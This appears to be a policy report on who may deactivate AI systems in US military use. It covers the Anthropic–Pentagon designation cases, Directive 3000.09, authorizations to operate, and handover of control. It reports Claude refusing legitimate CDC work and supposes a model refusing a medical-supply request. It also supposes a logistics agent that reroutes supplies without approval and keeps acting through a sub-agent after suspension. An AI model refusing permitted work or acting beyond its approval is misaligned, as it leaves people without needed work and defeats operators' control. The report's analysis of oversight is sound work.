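| Shut it off | Reasonably likely, then no longer argued | Anthropic cannot access or shut down a deployed model |
| Withdraw from supplying it | The firm might use this as leverage | Anthropic could decline to supply new models, and offered to help remove Claude |

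The evidence in the right-hand column comes largely from Anthropic's own executives. It is still fairly strong, because the department had the systems, had started auditing them for malicious changes, and did not dispute any of the evidence. The department did not claim that the audit had found anything.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at a US health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency and outside contractors to fix the problem. Nobody shut the model off, but the episode suggests that a trained model can obstruct legitimate work without anyone intending it, and that the customer may need the developer's help to correct the problem.

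In a second incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a defense software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael understood the executive to be questioning whether the use was proper. He identified nothing the company had done to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

Anthropic developed Claude Gov, but the model ran on partners' platforms, so a cloud company or contractor hosting it could presumably have shut down the servers. The June memorandum's policy against companies disabling AI systems would apply to those hosts too. An agency that concentrated on the developer, which never had a way to switch the model off, could leave the host still able to do so.

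### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes on 3 March, and each designation went before a different court. No administration had previously applied the first to an American company.

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | A defense procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
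| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

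Lin's March injunction blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. She wrote that it was "not for this Court to answer" the public policy question of whether the department or a private firm should decide what an AI tool is safe to do. If officials were worried about the chain of command, she noted, they "could just stop using Claude", which everyone agreed the department was free to do. But she thought the government had probably broken the law by going further, to punish a company for criticising it in the press.

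On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. Its judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and agreed to hear the case quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They gave less weight to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, than to the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. The decision applied only while the case continued and did not settle whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude.

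At a hearing in California on 30 July, the government's lawyers made a different argument. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Lin was unpersuaded because the same is true of the models that would replace Claude.

The judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and the department could state no reason to think it would turn to sabotage. The department had also broken its own rules. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth also did not explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he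 had considered.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand. That chance might have mattered, because the company could have quickly explained that it had no way to switch the model off. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order lacked any constitutional or statutory basis, because the company had not argued it fully enough. Her ruling leaves the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

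The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later under the broader statute. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on the refusals at the CDC and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. The majority found it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused during an operation, and held that the statute does not require malice. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought it does.

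By then the government had given up the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. The point about updates fits poorly with the evidence in the California case that the department controlled whether any new version went into use. The majority's argument about training is better supported, because training affects how the model behaves on a classified network even if the developer never changes it again.

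*D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a law firm's note in Mondaq, adds that the majority treated the lack of advance notice as a harmless error. The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. Lin had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about motive from the same events.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company complained that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later. Morse thought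 the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### What the rulings leave undecided

Both cases were about whether the department could exclude a supplier. Nobody asked either court to order a model stopped or kept running, so the rulings give little guidance on who has authority over a system already in use.

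The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would probably let the department exclude a firm that insisted on a remote shutoff. If a tendency to refuse is enough of a risk to justify exclusion, a supplier's ability to shut the model off must be a greater one. But the power to exclude a supplier doesn't make the shutoff illegal. If a contract expressly allowed a developer to suspend a model, and the developer did so during an operation, a court would have to decide whether the department could override the suspension, a question neither judgment resolves.

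The rulings also leave open whether the government can make an unwilling developer keep supplying a model. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic offered to help with the phase-out. On a classified network, the department or its contractor already has the weights, so the department might be able to keep an existing copy running without the developer's cooperation. It would need that cooperation to retrain the model or get a new one. Whether the department may keep using its copy after the contract ends depends on the licence, which neither court had to interpret.

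The D.C. Circuit's view of training could also affect firms that accept every lawful use. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and those refusals are sometimes mistaken. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the statute could be used against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's stated operational needs. A developer that wants defense work therefore has a reason to train its models to refuse less often, even when refusing would be right.

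### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI made its own deal with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Huamani. OpenAI says the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but only through the cloud. OpenAI runs its own safeguards around the models, and staff with security clearances work with the department.

If these terms operate as described, OpenAI kept more practical control than Anthropic, even though its contract conceded more. Anthropic's contract banned two uses, but the company could not see whether the department respected the bans. OpenAI's safeguards could block a request or flag it for review by staff with security clearances. Running the model in the cloud also keeps it off the computers inside weapons and vehicles, where it would be much harder to monitor or replace.

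Amodei called the arrangement's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked message to his employees. As a rival, he had an interest in saying so, but his doubt is reasonable. A classifier may receive a question about a building with nothing to indicate whether the answer will guide a missile. Cleared staff can find out more, but they depend on the department for network access and cannot discuss what they learn with most colleagues.

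OpenAI's safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the June memorandum. If the company can tighten a classifier whenever it likes, it can degrade the system without the government's approval, which agencies are supposed to prevent. The simplest solution would be to require the department's agreement before OpenAI changes a safeguard. The company would still run the safeguards but could no longer decide alone what they block.

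OpenAI published principles for its defense work in July 2026. Its employees can use them to decide when to object, but they bind the Pentagon only if a contract includes them. Contract papers that came to light in September suggest the Pentagon wanted the company to intervene less. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, reports that officials had asked for a model that rarely refuses military requests. OpenAI may not have delivered one. Even if it did, the model could still run behind OpenAI's classifiers and on servers that someone outside the Pentagon can switch off.

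### How long it took to replace Anthropic

On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, which would have meant by 1 September. In June, Michael said roughly two-thirds of the transition was complete, according to MeriTalk, which gives the final deadline as 29 September.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael put the move off Anthropic at about 90% complete for classified systems on 10 September, 189 days after the order. Work on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system built by Palantir, had moved "months ago". He expected the rest to follow by the end of September, seven months after Hegseth's announcement.

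These figures come from Michael, who had an incentive to present the move as a success. Conditions also favoured the move, because the president had ordered it and OpenAI, Google and xAI all had competing models ready. A department that depended on a more specialised model might take longer. Michael said it was a mistake for the department to have relied on a single model, whoever made it.

A commander who has no substitute for a model will be slow to switch it off, even if nobody disputes her right to do so. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of receiving the export letter in June. The department could presumably have shut down its copies of Claude just as fast, but its staff would have lost the tool during an active conflict and waited months for a full replacement. Instead, the department kept running a model it had formally declared a security risk.

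### The case for government control

Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can remove a company's chief executive for deciding which military operations his product may assist. If suppliers could veto lawful uses, they would hold part of the nation's military power without answering to the public for it. A firm's next owner could use that veto to stop the army from defending an ally, or a foreign government with leverage over the firm could demand its use.

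Soldiers also need to know before an operation that their equipment will work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to uncertainty about whether it will work. He says a firm may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly argued in a statement quoted by WFMD that the military needs "full access" to any model integrated into its sensitive systems.

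Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that his firm had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The firm wanted two limits agreed in advance, and the department was free to reject them by choosing another supplier.

This argument is weakest where it relies on the word "lawful", because the department's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful in a classified programme, and a court may never review their decision. A use can also be lawful without voters or Congress ever having approved it, if the law was written before AI could combine millions of harmless records into a profile of each citizen. But the remedy is better law and oversight. A supplier's ban protects the public only until the department finds a less scrupulous supplier, and in this case it found one within hours.

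### The case for the developer

A developer knows how it trained its model, which tests the model failed, and what went wrong for thousands of other users, none of which a customer can easily discover. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in one may be in all of them, including copies the developer cannot see. The government's lawyers strengthened this argument when they said models were too opaque for the department to evaluate. If that is true, the department needs the developer's warnings more than it needs an aircraft maker's.

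The developer also has a moral stake. An engineer who knows that a product will misidentify people as targets should not have to keep supplying it just because the customer is a government. The people in danger may be foreign civilians, who have no vote in the country using the model, or the soldiers relying on it. Letting the firm withdraw the model gives both groups some protection when officials are under pressure to keep using it.

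When a firm withdraws a model, outsiders can't easily check its reasons. Anthropic cited both Claude's unreliability and the company's own values for its ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which shows how hard it is to separate a defect from a disagreement. A firm with a general right to withdraw could call any disagreement a safety problem, perhaps sincerely.

### When the model is malfunctioning

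Most of the public argument was about restrictions on a model that worked. The two principles look different if the model is broken and nobody objects to how the military wants to use it.

Suppose the depot's logistics agent assigns ammunition and fuel to units. The developer learns from commercial customers that after many hours of running, the model starts to confuse similar part numbers and then reports that deliveries are correct. The depot's copy has the same weights, but the developer cannot see whether the fault has appeared there, and the colonel in charge has never heard of it.

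Democratic control does not justify leaving the agent running when the military doesn't know it is faulty. Voters, the president and the colonel all chose to send the right ammunition to the right unit, and the agent is failing to do that, so stopping it would serve their decision. But the decision to accept a known fault still belongs to the military. If half the convoys are already moving, the colonel may prefer an agent that makes one mistake in a hundred to no agent at all. She can have a sergeant check every order, or stop using the agent for ammunition. The developer does not know where the convoys are, so it cannot judge which choice would lead to fewer deaths.

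The developer's knowledge of its model is a stronger reason to require it to warn the military than to give it a remote shutoff. A firm that stopped the agent from its own offices would act without seeing the consequences, and its remote connection would be a target for attackers. Military aviation already divides the decision this way. After a fatal crash off Japan in November 2023, the American services grounded their V-22 Ospreys. Bell and Boeing build the aircraft and know its mechanics best, but they had no power to ground the fleet.

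A duty to warn is useful only if someone must respond. If the colonel ignores the warning because her superiors care more about the schedule, the developer should be able to take it to a senior official who is not responsible for the operation, and later to the congressional committees. The developer should also be free to stop supplying new copies and refuse to certify the faulty model for the task. These powers let the firm withdraw its support without seizing control of a system in use. They would be too slow for a fault that kills people within minutes, so the unit itself needs a way to stop the agent immediately.

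Lethal autonomous warfare is a harder case. Suppose a contract allows it and the developer then finds that the model mistakes ambulances for military trucks in poor light. This is clearly a defect, and unrestricted use would risk unlawful attacks, so the government's claim to choose among lawful uses gives it no reason to continue. The argument for letting the developer force a stop is strongest here, because the harm is irreversible and the developer may be the only party that knows about the fault. But the developer could send the test results to the department within minutes, whereas a shutoff might disable a system defending a base from missiles. If the department then refused to suspend the use that triggers the fault, it would be disregarding the laws of war, and legal accountability would be a much better remedy for that than a supplier's switch.

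A model can also malfunction by refusing a legitimate request. During an attack, for example, the depot's model might misread a request for medical supplies as an attempt to make poison and decline it. The D.C. Circuit took this danger seriously, and "full access" to the model would not remove it. The colonel can switch to another model or have her staff write the order by hand, but only the developer is likely to know how to retrain the model to stop making the mistake. To diagnose it, the developer would need to see the prompts that Claude Gov's arrangement hides from it. The department would have to choose between keeping the operation secret from the developer and getting the fault repaired.

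## Who in the chain of command may deactivate an AI system

A developer's warning about a faulty model is useful only if someone in the armed forces has authority to act on it. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's one detailed rule on machines that act by themselves, covers only weapons. An agent that books freight or defends a network comes under a general principle about AI and under the security rules for any software on a military network.

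### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current public version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Most of the directive's requirements for stopping a weapon concern its design. Both kinds of weapon must have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate their functions. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise end the attack or request more instructions. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Those officials must verify, among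 other things, that the weapon can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary of defense can waive their review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not guarantee that someone can halt an attack in progress. Operators of "operator-supervised" weapons, a subclass of autonomous weapons, must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. But the senior officials could in principle approve an autonomous weapon outside that subclass, such as one that flies beyond radio range.

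The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, this has no agreed definition, and American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible. A defense official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not contain that phrase. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think tank's analysis of the 2012 version, had already pointed out that department policy never used it.

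The directive also does not name anyone who must deactivate a misbehaving weapon. Its closest provision requires combatant commanders, who head the major commands, to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. A commander who knowingly kept using a weapon that was operating outside those limits would presumably breach that requirement.

### Whether the directive covers software agents

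The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Most office and support agents therefore fall outside it.

| What the agent does | Does Directive 3000.09 cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Plans deliveries | No, it is not a weapon system |
| Buys supplies | No, it is not a weapon system |
| Defends a network, or attacks an intruder's computers | No, the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities |
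| Recommends targets to human planners | Unclear |
| Chooses targets and sends armed drones to strike them | Probably, as part of a weapon system |

NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data labelled as a military facility. The reported cause was outdated data, so the strike is not evidence that a model misbehaved, but it shows that an operator can have full control of a missile even when the target list is wrong.

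Defense contractors are also promoting agents that would plan, test and carry out actions over several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear which of the directive's categories cover these agents. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes that software linking target identification to the strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would extend the directive's testing and deactivation requirements to planning software, but not to the freight agent.

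President Trump's June memorandum ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", so it would be a natural place to specify who may stop one. Officials were still working on it in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of Washington Post reporting. No new version was public by early December. Congress may see a new version before the public does, because a 2023 law requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

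Adevărul also reports that American and Russian negotiators in Geneva weakened a draft UN text on autonomous weapons in early September by removing a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Governments often resist binding themselves internationally to rules they follow at home, so the change is weak evidence about what the revised directive will contain.

### The "governable" principle

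In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", requires the department to design AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Unlike the directive, this principle applies to all of the department's AI, including a freight agent.

A project can satisfy this principle by building an off switch. The principle does not require anyone to be on duty to use the switch, nor does it set a time limit or give an officer the right to decide. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 makes consistency with the principles part of department policy. For other systems, the principles rest mainly on memoranda.

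The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed how projects follow a later memorandum from 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the memorandum's six tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction.

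Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, an off switch is of little use if nobody monitors the system. The division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Authorization to operate

Under a lesser-known rule, an authorizing official can take almost any software off a military network. The head of the responsible service, command or agency appoints this official, a senior officer or civilian who must formally accept the security risk of running a system before it goes into use. This acceptance, called an authorization to operate, can carry conditions and must be renewed or kept under continuous review.

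The authorizing official can also deny authorization. If the system is already running, its owners must then stop it and disconnect it from the network. This applies whether or not the system is a weapon and whether or not a private firm built it. This power makes the official the nearest equivalent to the aviation authorities who can ground a fleet of aircraft.

The department has begun explicitly applying this process to AI tools. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction from the department's chief information officer that took effect on 8 September 2026. For proprietary software, developers may use only AI services that have explicit cybersecurity approval and let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety.

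This power has limits when an agent misbehaves. The authorizing official judges risks to information and networks, and an agent that uses its own valid login to send fuel to the wrong port has not broken into any system. The official could still argue that the agent is corrupting shipping records. Administrators must also carry out the decision before it takes effect, and authorizing officials do not normally watch systems overnight.

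On 28 September Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone equipment, and such pressure to approve systems could make officials reluctant to stop them. The Department of War aims to cut the time for authorizations to operate from months to days or weeks, according to its announcement, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. Officials must also reuse one another's approvals and tests.

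Those rules make sense for a base facing drone threats, and they do not apply to logistics agents. If the department extended them to AI agents, refusing an agent would take more effort than approving it. Reusing approvals would also let several commands adopt the same faulty agent based on one set of tests. Each command would have its own authorizing official, so if one official withdrew approval, the agent would not automatically stop running in other commands.

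### What each official can stop

The authorizing official is one of several people who could stop the use of an agent. A combatant commander has wider authority over operations because federal law lets her direct subordinate forces in all aspects of military operations and logistics. She can order her staff to stop using an agent without first showing that it is a security risk, but she cannot give orders to another command's administrators.

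A program manager, who oversees the purchase and upkeep of a system, can hold back an update or ask the contractor for help. Only a contracting officer can give the contractor a formal order. The contracting officer can suspend work for up to 90 days if the contract includes the usual stop-work clause.

Cyber Command has the widest reach because it can order every part of the Department of Defense to take defensive measures on its networks. It normally acts through a subordinate headquarters, the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command. In November 2008, Strategic Command, which then had this responsibility, banned removable drives across the department after malware spread from a USB drive. A similar order could remove an AI agent from all of the department's networks, including those of commands that wanted to keep it.

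The department's AI office, led by the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, mainly evaluates and advises. Directive 3000.09 gives it no power to shut down a weapon, but it can act as the host on a platform it runs itself.

The published rules set no deadlines for stopping an agent, so the times below are estimates based on what each person would have to do.

| Role | What this person can stop | Likely speed | Main obstacle |
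| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational commander | Her own command's use of the agent | Minutes, if staff have the credentials | Other commands' systems |
| Program manager | Updates, and contractor support through the contracting officer | Hours to days | Contract terms and office hours |
| Authorizing official | The system's operation on the network | Hours if well briefed, otherwise days | Needs evidence of risk, and administrators to act |
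| Network defenders | Accounts, machines and connections on defense networks | Minutes locally, hours across the department | May not recognise misuse of a valid account |
| AI office | Services that it hosts | Minutes to hours | Only advises on other systems |

### A logistics agent at night

Suppose a combatant command uses a commercial agent to find new routes for delayed spare parts, and a person must approve each change. At two in the morning, the agent starts rerouting fuel and medical supplies without approval. The developer hosts the model in a government cloud, a contractor runs the harness, and the agent has an account in a booking system owned by Transportation Command, which moves the military's cargo.

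The duty officer at headquarters learns of the problem when a port calls to ask about a missing fuel delivery. She suspends the agent's task from her console. Whether she may do this without waking anyone depends on her commander's standing orders. The console shows that the agent has stopped, but a sub-agent keeps changing bookings.

Her best move now is to call Transportation Command, whose administrators can disable the agent's account. That stops the changes whatever the agent or its sub-agents do next. But neither she nor her commander can order it, because Transportation Command is a separate combatant command of equal rank. If it refused, perhaps because other shipments depended on the same account, the lowest official above both commands in the chain of command would be the secretary of defense.

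She can also ask her local network defenders to isolate any part of the agent on the command's own machines. They may hesitate because the agent is using a valid account and nothing looks like an attack. The contractor may agree to shut down the harness if she can reach its night staff by phone, but the program manager and contracting officer are probably asleep. She does not need the AI office's permission for any of these steps, and the developer has no place in the chain of command.

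The NSA director can issue emergency directives for national security systems, but this power might not cover the agent, because the legal definition of those systems generally excludes routine logistics software. The agent would qualify if its system held classified information, and otherwise only if the system fell into one of the definition's narrower categories.

By morning the commander may want the agent turned back on, because units are waiting for parts and she could have a sergeant check every change. The authorizing official might think the risk is still too high. If the commander appointed that official, she can probably settle the matter herself. If the official works for another command or agency, she would have to persuade the official or take the dispute up both chains of command.

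The table marks a rule as absent where the department's published rules do not answer the question. "Not made public" means outsiders cannot read the document that should contain the answer, if that document exists.

| Question | What is known | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must stop an agent that is not a weapon? | The governable principle requires the ability to stop it but names nobody | Absent rule |
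| How quickly must they act? | No deadline | Absent rule |
| May the duty officer act without permission? | Depends on the command's standing orders | Rule not made public |
| Who prevails if a commander wants the agent running and another agency's official does not? | Both can appeal to superiors | Absent rule |
| Who must receive a report of the incident? | The June memorandum ordered a policy with reporting requirements for AI in national security systems, due in September | Rule not made public |
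| Who must warn other commands that use the same agent? | Cyber Command can issue a warning, but no AI rule requires one | Absent rule |

Existing procedures for cyber incidents fit this case poorly. A Joint Staff manual from 2012 sorts events into categories such as intrusions, malicious software and denial of service. The closest category is "non-compliance activity", which was meant for authorised human users. A duty officer could file the agent's behaviour there, but the label would not show that an AI system had exceeded its task.

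### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth called for an "AI-first" military, and several deployments since then have added places where someone may need to stop an agent. The most sensitive of these are top-secret networks. After Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to selected users in April, Cyber Command and the NSA set up a joint task force to examine how they could safely run commercial models on such networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, says that a Cyber Command officer leads the group and that the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise.

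General Joshua Rudd, who announced the task force, heads both Cyber Command and the NSA. As commander of Cyber Command he can order defensive action on the department's networks, and as NSA director he can issue emergency directives for national security systems. This could make a shutdown faster, because one person could use either power. But he is also responsible for getting the models into use quickly, so he would have to judge a project he had promoted. The task force has not published any procedure for stopping a model.

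GenAI.mil, the department's platform for everyday AI use, is at the other end of the scale. A July 2026 photograph published by Vincent shows the AI office's GenAI.mil task force teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents. But in September an official with access to the platform told her, "I can't build agents." Access may differ between users, or the training may have started before the platform let users build agents.

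If thousands of staff start building agents, each becomes an operator with a tool to supervise. An authorization to operate would probably cover the platform rather than each agent they build on it. Officials would then be reluctant to withdraw it because of one faulty agent, since that would cut off everybody. The platform needs a way for the AI office to disable a single agent, and a rule about who may request it.

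Another four-star commander may soon be involved. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo under which the command must begin operating by 1 October 2027 and officials must send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned systems with industry. If other commanders use those systems in battle, the department will need to decide whether the new command can withdraw a faulty model from all of them. There is no rule on this for now, because the published mission statement does not settle it.

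According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law, but its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The November memo anticipates that Congress may not act in time, in which case the secretary could delegate the authority he already has.

### What Congress has required

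The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, does not name an officer who must stop a misbehaving agent. Its AI provisions mostly concern oversight. They require the department to tell Congress when it waives the review under Directive 3000.09, and they create a team to assess the department's AI models and a steering committee to prepare policy for systems more advanced than today's. These bodies could recommend a rule on shutdowns.

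The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* quotes a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS reports that the draft would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The draft would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but it does not define that term.

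Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite or waive by itself. But the reporting requirement covers weapons, so it would not apply to the logistics agent's night of unauthorised bookings.

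The draft would also bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The fiscal 2025 act already states, as national policy, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A 2024 framework under President Biden went further and prohibited agencies from removing humans from actions critical to such decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's main memorandum on AI and national security and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes that framework. The new classified annex may contain a replacement, and the detailed procedures for nuclear command are also secret, so this gap reflects rules that have not been made public.

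The Senate draft would therefore restore a public prohibition in firmer legal form. As of June, it had not reached the Senate floor, and the National Law Review reported in October that the final act was still unsettled.

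## Handing control from a firm to the military, and how it can fail

Directive 3000.09 and authorizations to operate cover systems that the armed forces already run, but not how the military would take over an agent that a firm is running. The United States appears to have no published procedure for a handover, meaning a transfer of authority over a running system from a firm to a government or military body, or back. It does have written procedures for two comparable transfers. Military commanders can take charge of civilian air traffic in an emergency, and during the 1950s the armed forces gradually took over nuclear weapons from a civilian agency.

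### What a handover has to settle

Suppose the developer of the depot's freight agent runs it on its own servers and agrees to hand it to the army if war breaks out. The agreement has to specify which event triggers the handover. "War" is vague, and a formal declaration might come too late. "Loss of control" is no easier to apply, because responders often learn the cause of an incident last. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control and graduated escalation for adversarial ones, so responders using its framework have to tell the two apart. They could act sooner on something they can observe directly, such as an agent that keeps making bookings after the depot has suspended it.

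Someone then has to declare that the trigger has occurred. The agreement should name the office responsible for this, with a deputy to cover nights, and give the developer a way to verify that the call is genuine. Otherwise a stranger could take over the agent by phoning the developer and claiming to be a general.

The army might receive any of four things without the others: the authority to give the agent tasks and stop it, access to the agent through credentials and control of the servers, the model's weights, or the developer's engineers, who could repair the model. A colonel who receives only authority must ask the developer to carry out every order. If she receives only the weights, she can run the model on the army's own computers but may have nobody who can fix it.

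The changeover is risky. If the developer gives up its off switch at noon and the army's logins do not work until six, nobody can stop the agent for six hours. The developer should keep its switch until the army has shown that its own works.

If the colonel orders the agent kept running and a civilian agency orders the developer to stop it, the engineer who receives both orders needs to know which one to obey. The agreement also has to specify when control returns to the developer and what the army must then do with its copy of the model.

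### Emergency control of air traffic

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a civilian agency, normally directs American air traffic. The *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, impose military restrictions on this traffic. NORAD's regional and sector commanders can do the same in their own areas, as can the head of Pacific Command for Hawaii and the Pacific territories.

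A commander can use the plan after declaring an air defense emergency, which requires a hostile air attack to be probable, imminent or under way. In a lesser emergency, the departments of defense, transportation and homeland security must agree that the restrictions are warranted. In either case, the commander must first consult the heads of the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration and, if time permits, try to get the secretary of defense's approval. Once ESCAT is in force, the commander has the final say on how far the measures go.

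Civilian controllers still direct the aircraft. The commander sends the restrictions to the FAA's national command centre, which calls back over a secure line to check that the order is genuine. It then instructs the regional centres, whose controllers carry out the order and report its effects. An eight-level priority list determines who may fly. The president and air defense missions come first, air ambulances sixth and ordinary civilian flights last. The agencies rehearse the procedure at least once a year without grounding any aircraft.

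The plan is weaker on how control ends. The commander who declared ESCAT also decides when to lift it, and there is no time limit. Military and civilian boundaries also do not match. The FAA's Kansas City centre, for example, deals with three NORAD sectors and could receive a different order from each. Presumably only the sectors' common superior could reconcile them.

On 11 September 2001, a civilian ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. The 9/11 Commission found that Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the FAA's command centre, gave the order after the centre learned that a plane had hit the Pentagon. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. The military's older emergency plan, SCATANA, also came into use that day, but the reference entry *Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* likewise attributes the grounding to the FAA. The FAA already had the radios,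 radar and trained controllers, so it could act without waiting for anyone to take over. For the same reason, a handover plan for an AI agent should never require the developer's engineers to wait for the military before they stop something dangerous.

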